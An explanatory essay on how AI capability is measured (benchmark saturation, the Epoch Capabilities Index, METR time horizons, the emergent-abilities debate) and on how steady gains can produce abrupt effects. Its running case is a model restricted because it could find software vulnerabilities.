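# Smooth AI Progress and Sudden Effects: Whether Absolute or Relative Capability Should Drive the Response

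## How AI ability is measured over time

Researchers measure AI progress by giving successive models fixed sets of tasks and recording how well they do. On scales that can cover many years of models, the results have mostly risen along curves regular enough that people use them to forecast. The effects on the world have been less regular, and some have seemed to arrive all at once. This raises the question of whether anyone can predict an abrupt effect from a regular curve. It also raises the question of whether society should respond to what a model can do (its absolute capability) or to how it compares with something else, such as earlier models, rival models or the people defending against it (its relative capability). "Capability" here means what a system can do when someone prompts it competently and gives it tools, whatever people actually use it for.

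Both questions came up in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that, because of the model's hacking ability, it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software weaknesses an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had also written many exploits, which are working methods of using such weaknesses, without human steering. One of the vulnerabilities had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected the same ability to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using it safely, and it still had to develop safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. So it gave the model to eleven large organisations, and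 to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software first.

The programmer Willison (2026) agreed with the decision the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Other commentators disagreed about whether Mythos was "on trend". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, though he thought the renewed ability to build bigger models came close to a break. He also thought that hacking ability had now crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the model about seven months ahead of trend on an index made only of hacking tests. The newsletter post *How good is Mythos?*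 allowed for anything from exactly on trend to several months ahead.

If Mowshowitz is right, anyone with the curve could have foreseen a model of roughly that general ability by roughly that date. It is much less obvious that they could have foreseen that it would find security holes in every browser. Anthropic was worried about what the model could do to existing software, and that worry would have applied equally to a model that arrived exactly on schedule. Whether this makes the trend irrelevant to the decision is harder to say, because the argument for giving defenders a head start depends on who else has the ability and how soon. Judging what the trend could have predicted, or whether it matters to the decision, requires knowing what the curves measure.

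### Benchmark scores and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right, and that percentage is a poor ruler at both ends. Any model too weak for the easiest task scores zero, however far below the mark it falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early models from the company OpenAI. Both would get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially the better model. At the top the trouble is the reverse: a model that already solves nearly everything has almost no points left to gain, and some of the missing points may belong to questions with errors in them. (Multiple-choice tests have a raised floor as well. With four options, blind guessing earns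 25%.)

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

Even if ability rises at a perfectly steady pace, scores on a single benchmark will stay near zero for a while, rise sharply, and then flatten just under 100%. A reader of that chart would see a long period of failure, a breakthrough and then a stall in progress, although ability rose steadily throughout. Forecasting from the chart also fails, because extending the steep part predicts scores above 100% and extending either flat part predicts no progress.

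### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, deals with the problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The method is the one in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Every model gets a single number for its ability, C. Every benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The slope depends on how widely the tasks range in difficulty: if they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, and the score climbs steeply. An S-shaped function then links the three:

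score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is close to 0 when x is very negative, exactly one half when x is 0, and close to 1 when x is large. So a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The table below applies the formula to an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 5. The abilities of the four named models are published estimates from Ho and colleagues. The last two rows show hypothetical successors to these models.

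| Model | Ability C | C − D | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | −0.70 | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | −0.33 | 16% |
| o1-high | 2.28 | −0.02 | 48% |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | +0.35 | 85% |
| Imaginary successor | 3.02 | +0.72 | 97% |
| Imaginary second successor | 3.39 | +1.09 | 99.6% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 0.37 in ability and by 13 percentage points on this test. o1 and GPT-5 also differ by 0.37 in ability, but their scores are 38 points apart. Another 0.37 beyond GPT-5 would add 12 points, and the next 0.37 would add fewer than 3. The same models score much closer together on WinoGrande, an older and easier test of common-sense reading. Its difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1 by convention, and the formula gives scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

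Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so the paper estimates them from 1,324 benchmark scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A standard least-squares fit adjusts every ability, difficulty and slope together until the formula reproduces those scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests. The fit uses no release dates or computing-power figures, so it does not assume that ability rises smoothly over time. When Ho and colleagues plotted the best models' ability against time, they still got a nearly straight line, rising about 0.55 units a year.

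The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes no predicted score. Epoch AI scaled its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. One unit in the paper equals roughly 24 points on the public index. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size the way degrees Celsius do, so a phrase like "a big leap" has no firm meaning. He seems right, so 14 points this year can't be read as the same amount of improvement, in any deep sense, as 14 points last year. This matters less when the index is used only to check whether a new model scores where its predecessors on the same scale would lead one to expect.

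A single score also hides which kinds of tasks a model is better at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On an index built only from software benchmarks, the order flips, with Astra at 164 and Fable at 167. The scale is least reliable at the top because the hardest benchmarks are also the newest. Few models have done well on them yet, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where they provide little information about difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

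### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds or less, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. The researchers recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They rated each task by the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, and used estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

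Then the models tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

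On the curve, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms, has a 64% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is 24 minutes, one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. This gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although the two grew at nearly the same rate.

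A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run unattended. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. When METR tried some of its own internal software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so the measured horizon depends heavily on who is timed.

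The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is less sensitive because an error that affects all models alike moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

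*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. The best models were passing through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent speed in those years may come from the way progress is measured.

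### Where the curves stood in late 2026

The original METR paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the years since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. By then the suite was also approaching saturation. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

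*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November. The new task suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the exponential growth continues, but that models are still weaker at work that requires judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

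Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the frontier on the ECI, meaning the best score at any given date, had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the rate had been 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents evidence that this was a real change of pace, and that evidence needs separate treatment. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, close to the figure from METR's own tasks.

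Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, starts the frontier at an index score of 122, with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable at the top of the index that same month, but that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

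The September trend line gives a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about six points above the line, at the upper edge of the interval, which puts it about five months ahead at the current rate of progress. Scatter alone should put about one new frontier model in twenty above that edge. The comparison is also a little rough, because Epoch re-estimates the scale as it adds models and benchmarks, so the November score and the September line are not based on the same data.

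## What makes progress smooth or sudden

Some people see a score like Fable 5.2's, six points above the trend line, as a sudden leap, while others see it as ordinary scatter. They disagree partly because "sudden" can mean at least four things: a mathematical jump, a fast rate, a trend break or a surprise.

A mathematical jump is a change from one value to another that skips the values in between. The record score on the ECI stays flat between releases and jumps whenever a better model comes out. These jumps needn't be surprising, since a new model's score can fall exactly on the trend line.

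Progress can be fast without being sudden. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but after two years of such doublings, anyone who has seen the chart would expect another.

A trend break is a result too far from the fitted curve for normal scatter to explain. A lasting change of slope in either direction will eventually produce such results. For example, if the ECI frontier's growth fell back from 14 points a year to the non-reasoning models' 6 points a year, the trend would break without a jump or fast progress.

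The same model can surprise some people more than others. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz wrote that he and others had expected AI to become this good at hacking fairly soon. He thought the timing had surprised even people at Anthropic, and that most people, including those in power, hadn't expected it at all. A real trend break can also be unsurprising, at least to the company that has just trained an unusually large model and seen its scores.

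### The choice of horizontal axis

Whether a curve looks smooth depends on what it is plotted against. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is ability, F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of ability.

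At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, a model trained with ten times as much compute as the trend allowed for would be about eight months ahead of schedule on a chart of ability against time. Separate estimates for the three LLaMA generations range from six to ten months. On a chart of ability against the logarithm of compute, the same model would be exactly on the trend line. Mowshowitz similarly allowed for size when he concluded that Mythos was not a trend break.

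Anyone planning for when an ability will arrive needs the chart with dates. The compute chart is better for telling whether researchers have found a better method, because extra hardware alone can't lift a model above the chart's trend line.

Plotting ability against successive releases is more likely to mislead, because the size of each jump depends on how often a company releases models. If two companies both improve by 14 ECI points a year, the one that releases a model every month gains just over one point each time, while the one that releases once a year gains all 14 at once.

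### How a test can create a jump

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that Mythos's hacking ability mostly reflected continuous improvement. Scores on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. He added that anyone can make continuous progress look discontinuous by converting it into a worse benchmark. For example, an AI that starts at IQ 100 and gains one point a year would appear to improve suddenly if the benchmark were the percentage of tasks requiring IQ 120 that it could do.

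The table below works through his example and adds a second test, whose tasks require IQs spread evenly from 110 to 130.

| Year | Ability | Score if every task needs IQ 120 | Score if tasks need IQ 110 to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 110 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 115 | 0% | 25% |
| 19 | 119 | 0% | 45% |
| 20 | 120 | 100% | 50% |
| 25 | 125 | 100% | 75% |
| 30 | 130 | 100% | 100% |

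The AI gains one point between year 19 and year 20, as it does every year. The leap from 0% to 100% happens because all the tasks on Alexander's test are equally hard.

Someone who knows the ability line and the requirement of 120 could predict the leap twenty years in advance. Someone who has only the scores would see a row of zeros and have nothing to extrapolate. Someone who knows the line, but can only place the requirement somewhere between 115 and 125, could predict only that the leap will come between years 15 and 25. So a forecaster can use a smooth curve to predict an abrupt change, but only as precisely as they can locate the requirement.

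Mowshowitz agrees that you can make any chart look discontinuous, and that you can usually make it look continuous too. But he thinks one description is usually the right one to focus on. When the tasks people care about are those above a certain level, a nearly continuous gain in ability has a discontinuous impact. He thinks it highly plausible that the automation of AI research will work this way. He compares the danger to adding fuel to make a car go faster when the engine will explode at some unknown point, so that adding the fuel smoothly rather than in steps doesn't help much.

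I don't think these positions conflict, since Alexander's is about ability and Mowshowitz's is mainly about effects.

If a test-writer chose the threshold that produces a jump, a different test will remove the jump. But a threshold can also be part of the task itself. A four-digit combination lock, for example, doesn't open when only three digits are correct, however anyone scores the attempt.

### Scales without equal units

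The IQ example assumes that every point represents the same amount of ability, which would make IQ an interval scale, like Celsius. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, also has a true zero, so 20 kelvin is twice as hot as 10 kelvin. This doesn't work for 20°C and 10°C because 0°C isn't a true zero. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the values.

Lewis objects that existing measures of AI ability have, at best, proper units for something related to capability, not for capability itself. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right on a maths test has 50% more right answers than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better at maths. Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head results, have equal steps only in the odds of winning. The ECI gets its spacing from the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes.

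Time horizons don't seem to measure ability directly, even though minutes have a true zero. METR's figures were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If minutes measured ability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The choice of axis also determines whether progress looks steady or explosive. Ho and colleagues found that they could convert their ability scores into time horizons fairly well with the formula

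time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

When C rises by 0.55 a year, the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year. Plotted over time, C follows a straight line and the time horizon follows an exponential, although both describe the same models. The shape of AI progress therefore depends on what one wants to measure.

Some claims hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. These include which of two models is better and when models reached a given level. Delays between groups of models also stay the same, so if open-weight models reach a level ten months after the frontier, the lag is ten months on any such scale. We can also say that one company moved from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's level faster than another.

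Claims that a model is "twice as capable" or "the biggest leap yet" can be true on one scale and false on another, as can most claims about acceleration. Suppose that time horizons at equal intervals are one, two, four and eight hours. Progress is accelerating if you count the hours gained, but steady if you count doublings. A simple conversion of units, such as from the *Rosetta Stone* paper's scale to the public ECI, doesn't change whether progress is accelerating, because it multiplies every slope by the same amount.

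A sharp bend in a graph of progress depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual curve does. If the slope suddenly doubles, smoothly stretching the vertical axis multiplies the slopes just before and after the bend by the same factor, so the slope still doubles there. A logarithmic axis can straighten an exponential curve, but only a scale that itself changes abruptly at that level of ability could remove a sharp bend.

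### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about metrics and jumps well before Mythos. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On a test of arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The scores of Google's LaMDA models didn't rise sharply on the same test until 10^23 operations. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning,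 even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with no major change of design, after about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could partly explain the jumps. On six of the tasks, the models assigned more probability to the right answers well before their scores rose. But Wei and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit.

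*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes sudden jumps in measured ability mainly to scoring. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is p^L. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 on five-digit answers, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

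To test this, they collected GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers in two ways. As the models got larger, their scores jumped under all-or-nothing marking but improved smoothly when measured by how many digits one would have to change, insert or delete to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under all-or-nothing marking. The earlier tests had been too small to distinguish a very low score from zero.

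They then looked at the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% appeared under just two metrics, both of which give an answer either full marks or none. As Alexander did with the IQ test, they also made an ability seem to emerge in image models, by counting only the images that a model reproduced to within a chosen margin of error.

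"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that some claimed emergent abilities were mirages, but it doesn't rule out that models can have them. It also says that the best metric may depend on what people want. For example, someone who needs a sum done usually needs every digit to be right. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and several later experiments have found jumps or thresholds that remain when the metric is changed.

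For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their test scores against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the text it trains on. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and maths word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold on the exam questions remained when they used continuous metrics, but scores rose gradually after it rather than jumping.

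Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance contributes to sudden jumps in capability. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. At many sizes, one group of models mostly succeeded and another mostly failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. A chart with one model per size can therefore show a sudden jump when a lucky run follows an unlucky one. No runs succeeded below a minimum size, but above it the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size.

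Abilities can also arrive abruptly during a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined saved versions of small language models from ten training runs at each of five sizes. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, at a different point in each run. The change coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier parts of the text a model draws on. Copying those patterns into the version from just before the jump gave that version most of the ability. The jump is hard to explain as an effect of scoring, because the model itself had changed.

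All this is compatible with smooth overall progress. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues that language modelling consists of many separate skills, which networks learn one by one. If thousands of skills each appear abruptly but at different times, their average will rise smoothly. The average is then much easier to forecast than a particular skill. Zhao and Baherwani's experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, though, so they can't show how often frontier models make jumps that matter.

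### Testing for a trend break

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit isn't enough to show that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier scores, placing the bend at the date that gave the best fit, and counted it as an acceleration if the slope at least doubled. The best fit put the bend at April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold.

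Ho and colleagues also tried the method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. If there is a one-in-five chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration, a positive result raises that chance only to about two in five. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

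Epoch AI's 2026 analysis used a stricter test, cross-validation, which judges a curve by how well it predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each dataset, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They measured each curve's error in predicting later results, mainly over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated both steps. They also ran versions that filled in daily values between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

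Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual metrics well, so the analysis is much better evidence that progress sped up than of which curve it will follow next.

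The cause is also uncertain, because companies began using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic rewards) and more computing power per answer at around the same time. The bend that Ho and colleagues found also occurred roughly five months before the first reasoning models, so either its estimated date is inaccurate or something else contributed.

Lewis suggests instead that the trend steepened because the way capability was measured changed. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separated models more sharply than older ones. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and models were moving from one to the other at about the time the trend steepened. These shifts would amount to an abrupt change of scale, which can put a bend in a straight trend line. The ECI and the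 time horizon would then share a distortion, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive.

The fourth metric fits either account. It comes from WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and a straight line predicted it best. Lewis would expect no bend in a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't targeted WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration there.

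## How steady gains can produce abrupt effects

AI ability that rises at a constant rate can still have abrupt effects, whether or not progress sped up in 2024. Whether it does depends on how the outcome people care about changes with ability. That outcome can change abruptly when AI competes with a rival whose ability stays the same, when a task has many steps, when costs fall, when unused opportunities have piled up, or when a company releases a model.

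### Contests with a fixed rival

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, argues that engines and chess programs improved steadily but suddenly matched horses and human players. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years after 1700, and for the first 120 years horses were unaffected. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. According to Jones, a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90%. He saw a similar pattern in his own job. One December, language models were answering some of the questions that new colleagues used to bring him, and six months later 80% of the questions had gone.

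The Elo formula shows why this happens:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the rival's, and a draw counts as half a win. A program that starts 800 points behind a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year begins with an expected score of 1%. Its expected score reaches 9% after eight years, 50% after 16 and 91% after 24. The grandmaster sees little change for the first eight years and loses the lead in the next eight, though the program improves at the same rate throughout.

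Jones's own figures don't quite fit the formula. Ten years at 50 points a year is 500 points, enough to raise the expected score from about 19% to 81%. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points, or about 15 years at that rate. The year 2000 is also an awkward starting point, because IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But the claim of steady progress holds up well. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, found regular gains in the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018. The one notable exception was a jump worth about four years of normal progress in 2008, when the organisation that rates the programs started using faster computers just as a strong new program appeared.

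A bigger weakness is that the formula describes a contest with only one rival. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the highest on record. At 50 points a year, a program would take 42 years to cross that range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the actual time from beginner to superhuman level at about 49 years. So programs may have caught up with each player suddenly, but they took decades to catch up with players at every level.

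For the effect to be abrupt, the rival's ability also has to stay the same. If the grandmaster improved by 40 points a year, the program would gain only ten points a year on them, and going from 10% to 90% would take 76 years. Horses couldn't improve in response to engines, but people who defend computer networks can use the same AI models as the attackers.

People also kept horses almost entirely for pulling things. At 20% a decade, engines would have improved by just 44% between 1930 and 1950, but that was enough to replace horses once engines were close to being the cheaper way to do that one job. Someone whose job has twenty parts doesn't become redundant in the same way when a machine gets better at one of them.

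### Chains of steps

Some tasks, such as adding numbers digit by digit, succeed only if every step does. A model that gets each of n independent steps right with probability p succeeds with probability p^n. The table shows the probability of success for tasks of 10 and 32 steps. In the last column, the model notices every failed step and retries it once.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 32 steps, one retry each |
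|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 82% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 99.7% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99% turns a 32-step task from a near-certain failure into a likely success, because the error rate falls tenfold. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. If every step takes a person equally long, a time horizon that doubles every four months corresponds to an error rate that halves every four months. At that pace, a model that starts with a 10% error rate would go from a 3% to a 67% success rate on the 32-step task within a year.

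Real steps are rarely independent, and this usually makes the change more gradual. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on the easier half of computer networks and 81% on the harder half. The average is still 90%, but the model now completes 36% of the 32-step tasks instead of 3%, nearly all of them on the easier networks. As the model improves, it will master the harder networks later, so overall success will rise in stages.

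Retries can make the change more abrupt. At 90% accuracy per step, one retry of each failed step raises success on the 32-step task from 3% to 72%. A model that starts detecting its own mistakes can therefore improve suddenly even if its accuracy on the first try stays the same. Restarting the whole task also helps, though less efficiently. With 20 independent attempts, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. But retries don't help a model that fails the same way every time because it lacks necessary knowledge, and they aren't available if the first mistake sets off an alarm or deletes the only copy of a file.

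### Falling costs

People tend to attempt something when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

p × V > c

Here p is the probability of success, V is the value of succeeding and c is the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs $100 and works one time in ten, trying is profitable only for targets worth more than $1,000. If the cost falls 13-fold, that threshold drops to $77.

The figure of 13 comes from Epoch AI. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks that cover maths, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. In their example, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science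 exam, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later, a 750-fold fall that is much faster than the average.

If the cost falls by a factor of k each year, targets whose values span a factor of R all become worthwhile within ln R / ln k years. For a tenfold range and a 13-fold annual fall, that is ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years, or about 11 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites Erol and colleagues, who found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one maths benchmark and a 3.23-fold fall on another.

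| Annual fall in cost | Time to reach all targets in a tenfold range | Time to reach all targets in a thousandfold range |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 24 months | 5.9 years |
| 5-fold | 17 months | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 3 years |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 24.5-fold | 9 months | 2.2 years |

So the effect is abrupt only if many targets have similar values. If one target is worth $1,000 and another is worth $1 billion, more than five years will pass between reaching the first and reaching the second, even with 13-fold growth each year.

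The calculation also treats the price of AI as the whole cost of an attempt. Suppose an attempt takes $100 of computing and $20 of somebody's time. After one 13-fold fall in the price of computing, the total drops from $120 to about $28. A second 13-fold fall brings it to about $21, and no further fall can bring it below $20. Cheaper computing also doesn't reduce a criminal's risk of arrest.

Better reliability makes AI cheaper to use even when the price of an attempt stays the same. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c / p, so raising the success rate on a 32-step task from 3% to 72% cuts that cost 21-fold.

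### Stocks of untouched opportunities

The oldest flaw Mythos Preview is reported to have found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Flaws like this accumulate because programmers keep adding them and nobody can find them. A tool that can find them can therefore uncover decades of flaws at once.

Suppose programmers add 100 such flaws a year for 20 years, and then somebody builds a tool that finds 60% of them. Its first search finds 1,200 flaws, but after that it finds only 60 new ones a year. The first search finds as many flaws as the next 20 years combined, and this burst requires no further improvement in AI.

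A burst this large requires the flaws to be about equally hard to find. If F(C) is the share of flaws that a model of ability C can find, then an improvement from C₁ to C₂ makes a further

stock × (F(C₂) − F(C₁))

flaws reachable. Take a stock of 2,000 flaws whose difficulties are spread evenly over 40 ECI points. At 14 points a year, models would work through them over almost three years, at about 700 a year. If the same flaws were all within five points of each other, models would go from finding none to finding all of them in a little over four months.

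Nobody knows how widely the remaining flaws vary in difficulty, because they haven't been found. Older tools and human experts have presumably removed many of the easy ones, which would leave the rest concentrated among the harder ones, but this is a guess.

This effect also fades as people find and fix the existing flaws, so the first group to search gets most of the benefit or does most of the damage. That is why the organisations that maintain critical software got Mythos Preview before anyone else. New code adds more flaws, but only at the yearly rate.

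### Release decisions

Even if a company's best internal model improves a little every week, outsiders see nothing until a release, and the gains they see then vary widely in size. In Epoch AI's data, thirteen reasoning models in turn set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The average gain from one to the next was just over two points, but gains ranged from 0.3 points (GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025) to six (o1, in December 2024).

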